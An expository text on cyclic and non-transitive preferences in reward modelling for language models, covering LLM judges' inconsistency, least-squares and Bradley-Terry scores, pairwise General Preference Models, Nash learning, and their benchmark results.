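A dataset can contain a cycle only if its comparisons form a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, so each response in the loop must appear in at least two comparisons. In reward-model datasets such as HH-RLHF, a response typically appears in only one, so the data cannot show a cycle even if the annotators' preferences are cyclic. If annotators rank several responses at once, each ranking is transitive by design, and cycles can come only from combining different rankings.

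Votes are more informative when people rank all the candidates. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that documents a Condorcet cycle in a large electorate.

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to compare responses instead of paying people to do it. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using other language models' responses to a standard set of instructions. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions for which a judge's preferences among three models' responses were not transitive.

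| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were least consistent when all three models were close. Each row covers only one set of three models, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all sets drawn from 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles hardly changed and was not far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

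Much of the inconsistency came from *position bias*, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons for more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes cyclic even when swapping the order of the responses changed none of them. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more non-transitive preferences, and so did letting them declare ties. Both judges are old models, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

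When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions and both orders, they found no cycle among the 20 models. The strength of the preferences still didn't fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo, also one of the 20 models, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

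Such differences matter when a leaderboard compares every model with the same opponent. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as that opponent in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the results gave a ranking closer to one based on human votes.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure, 68%, for another judge, Qwen2.5-Max, but they measure something different. They treat a preference that changes with the order of presentation as a tie, and count the share of responses that belong to a group connected by cycles. A single reversed comparison can put every response in such a group. In the example where 0 beats 101, this measure would be 100%, although scores could still correctly order all but one of the 5,151 pairs.

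Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's preferences. Removing the comparisons that caused cycles, about a fifth of the data, reduced the measure from 64% to 51%. The judges became more consistent but little more accurate, as their agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Utilities for language models' own choices

Researchers have also fitted utilities to language models' stated preferences, usually by asking a language model to choose between two outcomes many times and fitting Thurstone's model to the choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) credits Mantas Mazeika and colleagues with validating this approach in 2025 on political preferences and on how language models value lives.

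*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven language models and four kinds of outcome, concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The models also passed checks for transitivity. This is good evidence that a single ranking describes most of these choices, but high accuracy is easier to achieve when the options in most pairs are far apart in utility. The fitted preferences also did not work as incentives for the models' behaviour.

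Preferences are less orderly when the comparisons are harder. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 openly available language models five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's original set. They described each set in six formats, for a total of 30 tests per model, and calculated the probability of each choice directly from the model's output. A model passed a test if its majority choices were transitive for every three of the five gambles in the set.

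The models passed between 9 and 30 of the 30 tests. Those trained to follow instructions passed 24.4 on average, and the others passed 19.9. About 5.5% of all triples were cyclic, and two thirds of these cycles ran in the direction Tversky predicted for people. Song and colleagues report that violations were far more common than in human studies with the same gambles. They did not test the leading commercial models.

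Small changes in the questions also affected the results. Models passed 78% of tests when the chance of winning was written as a percentage and 70% when it was written as a fraction. When twelve of the models were given their ten most recent choices, the average number of passes fell from 22.7 to 11.1. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, improved the fit of the mixture model. Song and colleagues attribute this to choices becoming more like coin tosses, not to more coherent preferences.

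Asking for numbers tests the consistency of preferences more strictly than asking for choices. Suppose a language model estimates that a traveller would pay £300 for one flight and £250 for another, but only £10 to switch from the second to the first. The answers agree that the first flight is better, but no utility measured in pounds fits all three. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for similar numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large and persistent departures from even the best-fitting utility function. A booking assistant that fits a utility to such answers may therefore recommend different flights depending on which questions it asked.

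## The best single score for cyclic data, and models that keep the remainder

A learner can fit a score to answers that contain a cycle, but no score will agree with all of them. The best score depends on how we measure error. We can choose the score that contradicts the fewest comparisons, or the one that comes closest to the strength of each preference. These two scores can rank the options differently, even when there are only three. Pairwise preference models score two options jointly, so they can represent the cycle and we don't have to choose between the two measures.

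### Contradicting the fewest comparisons

Suppose we draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Once those arrows are gone, we can rank the options so that every remaining arrow points down the ranking. Conversely, if we remove the arrows that contradict a given ranking, no cycle remains. The smallest feedback arc set therefore has as many arrows as the best ranking has contradictions.

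Finding that set is the NP-hard problem that came up earlier in extracting a ranking from pairwise answers, and it stays NP-hard even when every pair has a clear winner. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. Good algorithms avoid checking them all, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of options.

The best ranking may also be arbitrary. Let the *margin* m(x, y) be the strength with which x beats y, such as a lead in votes or the logarithm of the odds, so that m(y, x) = −m(x, y). Suppose that

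m(A, B) = 3, m(B, C) = 1 and m(A, C) = −1.

When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B each contradict one comparison. If we weight each contradiction by its margin, B ≻ C ≻ A is the worst of the three because it reverses A's win over B, which has the largest margin (3). The other two rankings still tie.

### Splitting margins into scores and a remainder

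The other aim is to choose scores whose differences are as close as possible to the margins. If we measure closeness by squared error, we minimise

the sum over all pairs of [m(x, y) − (u(x) − u(y))]².

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each u(x) is 0, so

the sum over y of [m(x, y) − u(x) + u(y)] = 0.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so we can make the scores sum to 0. The equation then reduces to n·u(x) = the sum over y of m(x, y), where n is the number of options. An option's score is therefore its average margin against all n options, counting its margin against itself as 0.

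In the example, u(A) = (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, u(B) = (−3 + 1)/3 = −2/3 and u(C) = (1 − 1)/3 = 0. The *remainder* is each margin minus the difference between the two scores.

| Pair | Margin | Difference in score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The remainder is the same size for every pair in the cycle. The squared margins add up to 11, of which the scores account for 8/3 and the remainder for 25/3, or 76%. The two parts sum to 11 because each option's remainders sum to 0, which makes the cross terms cancel.

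Sorting by these scores gives A, C, B. This ranking contradicts two of the three comparisons, although other rankings contradict only one. Least squares puts B last because its heavy loss to A outweighs its narrow win over C.

Mathematicians call this split a *Hodge decomposition*. The differences in score behave like water running downhill, and the remainder like water circulating without any change in height. With all pairs compared, the remainder for x over y equals the average, over all options z, of

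m(x, y) + m(y, z) + m(z, x).

The remainder therefore disappears only if the margins cancel around every triangle, which is a stricter condition than having no cycles. In the earlier example with equal margins, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 75% of the time. The options have a clear order, but A's margin over C is not the sum of the other two margins, and the remainder accounts for one ninth of the total. So a nonzero remainder is not evidence of a cycle, even though papers often call it "cyclic".

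When there is a remainder, the scores also depend on which other options we include. Suppose we add three exact copies of C to the example, making four in all. A's average falls to (3 − 4)/6 = −1/6 and B's rises to (−3 + 4)/6 = 1/6. The ranking reverses from A, C, B to B, C, A, although no comparison has changed. Without a remainder, this could not happen, because each difference in score would equal the margin between the two options.

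Least-squares scores are much easier to compute than the smallest feedback arc set. If some pairs are missing, the scores are no longer simple averages, but solving a system of linear equations still gives them, as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

In a balanced cycle of three options, where all three margins are equal, the least-squares scores are all 0. These scores treat every pair as a toss-up, whereas a ranking that breaks the cycle at an arbitrary point gets two of the three pairs right. The ranking is therefore better for predicting winners, but the equal scores are better if the aim is to avoid naming a best option that the data don't support.

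### Bradley-Terry and the Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model treats a balanced cycle in the same way. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so all the utilities are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, no matter how much more data of the same kind is added.

A related problem arises when one score has to describe people with different preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who gave each answer. It proves that when there is hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

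This follows from the link between fitted utilities and wins. If the data contain every pair equally often, sorting options by utility gives the same order as sorting them by number of wins. With enough data, an option's wins are then proportional to its average Borda points per person. This holds even if no individual's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Least squares gives the same ranking if each margin is one option's lead in votes over the other.

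This is why the model put A ahead of C when two of the five annotators ranked A ≻ B ≻ C and the other three ranked C ≻ A ≻ B. If the data included only A and C, C would win. Nobody ranks B first, but including it changes which of the other two scores higher. A developer who chooses which responses annotators compare therefore has some influence over the winner, perhaps without knowing it.

The Borda winner, A, is a defensible choice here because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank C last. But a developer who wants the response that most people prefer would need a different method. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement appears as a wide spread instead of being averaged away.

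### Scoring pairs of options

In the early 1980s Peter Fishburn developed a theory of utility that keeps the remainder. It replaces the difference u(x) − u(y) with a function φ(x, y) that only has to be *skew-symmetric*, meaning that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). A person prefers x to y if φ(x, y) is positive. To compare two lotteries, one averages φ over pairs of outcomes, with one outcome drawn independently from each lottery. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) describes the theory as a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If φ(x, y) equals u(x) − u(y), the average is the difference in expected utility.

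The margins in the example can serve as φ. A coin toss between A and C has an average margin of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 over B, so this person prefers the coin toss to B, even though she prefers B to C.

A table of φ for n options contains n(n−1)/2 numbers and covers no new options. Machine learning models therefore compute φ from a short description of each option. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, describe an earlier "blade-chest" model for games, which gives each player a list of numbers for attack and another for defence. With one number in each list, a for attack and b for defence, the margin is

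m(x, y) = aₓbᵧ − bₓaᵧ.

Swapping x and y changes the sign of the formula. If b is 1 for every option, the formula becomes aₓ − aᵧ, an ordinary difference in scores. With different values of b, it can represent a cycle. The pairs (1, 0) for A, (−1, 3) for B and (0, −1) for C reproduce all three margins in the example exactly.

We can also draw each pair of numbers as an arrow from the centre of a circle. Then x beats y if y's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from x's. Three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors.

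Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, apply this formula to chatbot responses in their General Preference Model. A language model reads the prompt and one response and outputs k pairs of numbers. For two responses, the margin is

m(x, y) = the sum over l of λₗ · (aₓₗbᵧₗ − bₓₗaᵧₗ),

where the weights λₗ can depend on the prompt, so that accuracy might count for more in one conversation and style in another. The logistic function turns the margin into a probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough pairs of numbers, the formula can reproduce any table of margins.

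The General Preference Model needs less computation than a classifier that reads two responses together. To compare every pair among 100 responses, the classifier must run 4,950 times, while the General Preference Model runs 100 times and the rest is simple arithmetic. Its predictions also can't depend on which response comes first.

### Adding a score back

A model that gives each response only one pair of numbers, drawn as an arrow, can't represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. A response beats only those whose arrows lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from its own, so the whole cycle would have to fit in that half-turn. But within it, each response beats all those further anticlockwise, so the responses are ranked in order and can't form a cycle.

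Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove this and propose a model that adds an ordinary score r to the formula:

m(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + the General Preference Model's margin.

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a term with a fixed maximum to the scores, so a response with a large enough score can beat every member of any cycle. Duan and colleagues' 2017 model had also combined a term for each player's strength with a term for the interaction between two players.

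Two pairs of numbers can sometimes represent both a cycle and a dominant response without a separate score, with one pair for each. Huang and colleagues also present a theorem that, however many pairs a model has, there is some cycle to which a dominant response can't be added. The proof has a gap because it rules out a dominant response only for one fixed choice of numbers for the responses in the cycle. Other numbers could represent the same cycle, and the paper's own construction for two pairs provides some that allow a dominant response.

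The claim does hold if the model must reproduce the sizes of the margins as well as the winners. Suppose five responses are arranged in a circle, and each beats the next two by the same margin. Representing these margins takes two pairs of numbers for each response. In a model with only those two pairs, any further response has an average margin of 0 against the five, so it can't beat them all.

The two parts of the hybrid model match the Hodge decomposition only if the numbers in each position average 0 over all responses. In one trained model, where each response has a single pair of numbers treated as an arrow of length 1, the averages were about 0.13 and −0.51. Before weighting, a response's average margin in the supposedly cyclic part could therefore be as large as 0.53, compared with a maximum of 1 for any single margin. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may contain some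 information about the ranking.

### When no option is best

When options have scores, the best option is the one with the highest score, but in a pairwise model every option may lose to some other. Game theory can replace the single best option with an equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player secretly chooses an option, and the player whose option wins the comparison receives the winning margin from the other. Players can also choose at random, with any probabilities. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium whenever the number of options is finite.

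In the example, the equilibrium is to choose A with probability 1/5, B with 1/5 and C with 3/5. This mix's average margin against B is (1/5) × 3 − (3/5) × 1 = 0, and its average margins against A and C are also 0. When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C is the most likely choice because the margin between A and B is the largest, even though A has the highest least-squares score.

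Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback (2024) applies this idea to language models. Two models write responses to the same prompt, and each is trained to maximise the probability that people prefer its own. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium gives all the probability to one response exactly when that response beats every other. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses, because if it mixed only two, one would beat the other and a model would do better by always choosing the winner.

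Liu and colleagues see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since training on a reward model without a penalty tends to converge on a single response. But mixing protects minorities only when no response beats every alternative by majority vote. If one does, even with 51% of the votes, the equilibrium always chooses it, however strongly the other 49% object.

The equilibrium also depends on what the players maximise. If the margins 3, 1 and 1 are log-odds, the probabilities of winning are about 95%, 73% and 73%. Players who maximise the probability of winning would choose C about half the time and A and B about a quarter of the time each. Zhang and colleagues' training method maximises log-odds, whereas most related methods maximise the probability of winning.

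In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play. Each round of training makes the language model more likely to give responses that do well against its current ones. When preferences are cyclic, the model can keep returning to the same responses, because each round moves it towards responses that beat its most likely current ones. The usual guarantee therefore covers the average of the models from all rounds. In Huang and colleagues' version, which they ran for three rounds in their experiments, the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

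### How well pairwise models predict

Pairwise models do very well on data built to contain cycles. Zhang and colleagues built such data from responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, using a different quality to decide each comparison in a cycle. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of comparisons correctly in all four datasets. Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% correctly in one dataset and about 62% in the others, close to the two-thirds maximum for a strict ranking of three options in a cycle. These results confirm that the model can learn cycles, but no person expressed these cyclic preferences.

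The advantage has been tiny for human choices and game results. Duan and colleagues tested their model on five datasets about sushi, jokes, an election and a fighting game. It was more accurate than Bradley-Terry by at most 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation between test runs. They found many cycles in one of the sushi datasets, but it has only about five comparisons for each pair of items, so many of those cycles could be due to chance.

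Early results on chatbot responses looked much better. Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Gemma-2B, a small language model, and scored them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Bradley-Terry averaged 74.9% and the General Preference Model up to 82.3%. When Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on the same collection of comparisons, Bradley-Terry reached 79.8% and the General Preference Model 81.0%. At the sizes both studies tested, one or two pairs of numbers, the General Preference Model's lead fell from about 5.5 points to about 1. Most of the original lead therefore seems to have come from a weak Bradley-Terry model.

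The hybrid model does slightly better. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, its Gemma-2B version scored 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. The 8-billion-parameter version led Bradley-Terry by 0.85 points. Huang and colleagues emphasize the test's Ties section, where several answers are equally correct. But scores there move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies 102 questions, and the larger hybrid model's lead is one question.

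For both base models, the hybrid with one pair scored higher than the General Preference Model with two. Apart from rules about the size of the numbers, the hybrid is a special case of that model, since an ordinary score is a pair whose second number is constant. Its advantage therefore can't come from representing more kinds of preference. A built-in ranking evidently makes learning easier, which is a point in favour of scores.

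### Training chatbots on pairwise models

A more demanding test is whether training with a pairwise model produces a better chatbot. The papers use AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts against a reference model's answers. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also includes a *length-controlled* win rate, which corrects for this.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two methods, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) and their own general preference optimisation (GPO). The table gives the results after three rounds, with the Bradley-Terry result first and the pairwise result second.

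| Method and size of preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion parameters | 40.0% → 36.1% | 42.1% → 45.6% | +17% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.2% → 37.7% | 44.2% → 48.3% | +20% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.6% → 39.5% | 40.9% → 41.6% | +22% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 40.4% → 39.0% | 38.6% → 41.5% | +65% |

Switching to a pairwise model raised every uncorrected win rate and lowered every length-controlled one. The chatbots had learned to write longer answers, which probably explains much of the gain in uncorrected win rates. In a later comparison using SPPO and a different judge, Huang and colleagues found the General Preference Model ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points on the length-controlled measure. Their hybrid model did better with the small preference model, at 43.0% against 40.1% for Bradley-Terry, but the difference almost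 disappeared with the larger preference model.

Umer and colleagues reprint the figures in the table and then report a much larger gain for a new method. For each prompt, the chatbot writes eight responses. A General Preference Model with three pairs of numbers compares the responses separately on each pair, giving each response an average margin against the other seven for each pair. The method rescales the three sets of averages to have the same spread and adds them up. Training then makes responses with high totals more likely. If the chatbot seems to be improving on only one of the three, a separate controller reduces that one's weight.

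This method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for similar training on a Bradley-Terry model. Without the length correction, the gap was smaller, 48.3% compared with 40.5%, and the new method's answers were shorter. The new method also did better on three other tests. Language models judged the answers in AlpacaEval, so these results don't establish how much people would prefer the new chatbot.

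### Cycles or extra dimensions

The new method's gain probably doesn't come from cycles. A response's average margin against the other seven is, up to a constant factor, its least-squares score for the pairwise margins, so taking the average discards the remainder. If three responses formed a balanced cycle, each would get 0, just as in a Bradley-Terry fit. Cycles could still have an indirect effect, because the chatbot's responses change during training and the averages change with them. Within each update, though, every response gets a single number.

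Umer and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the ability to represent cycles doesn't fully explain the gain. One pair of numbers is enough to represent a cycle, but with one pair the win rate was only 44.2%, close to the Bradley-Terry result. It rose to 51.9% with two pairs and 56.5% with three, then fell slightly with more. Rescaling all three pairs together instead of separately lowered the win rate by 4.2 points, and turning off the controller lowered it by 3.7. The prompt-dependent weights can't explain the gain either, because the main experiments gave every pair the same weight.

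These results fit a simpler explanation, that several separate scores are harder to exploit than one. A chatbot trained on a single score can raise it by improving whichever quality affects it most, such as length. With three scores on a common scale, the chatbot loses more by neglecting two of them. One could test this by training three ordinary scores that can't represent cycles and combining them in the same way. Umer and colleagues do not include such a model in their comparisons.

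Huang and colleagues got their best results by giving the ranking part extra weight at first and bringing in the cyclic part gradually. The cyclic part's weight was 0 in the first round and only about a quarter of the ranking part's in the third. With the small preference model, this schedule raised the length-controlled win rate from 43.0% to 44.8%. Schedules that began with the cyclic part did worse than constant weights.

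The standard tests of preference models can't show whether a pairwise model predicts people's choices better than several scores do. RewardBench uses one pair of responses for each prompt, and most of RewardBench 2 uses one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so neither gives a model credit for representing a cycle. A suitable test would have people compare all three pairs among three responses, often enough to distinguish cycles from mistakes, and then measure which approach better predicts new choices.
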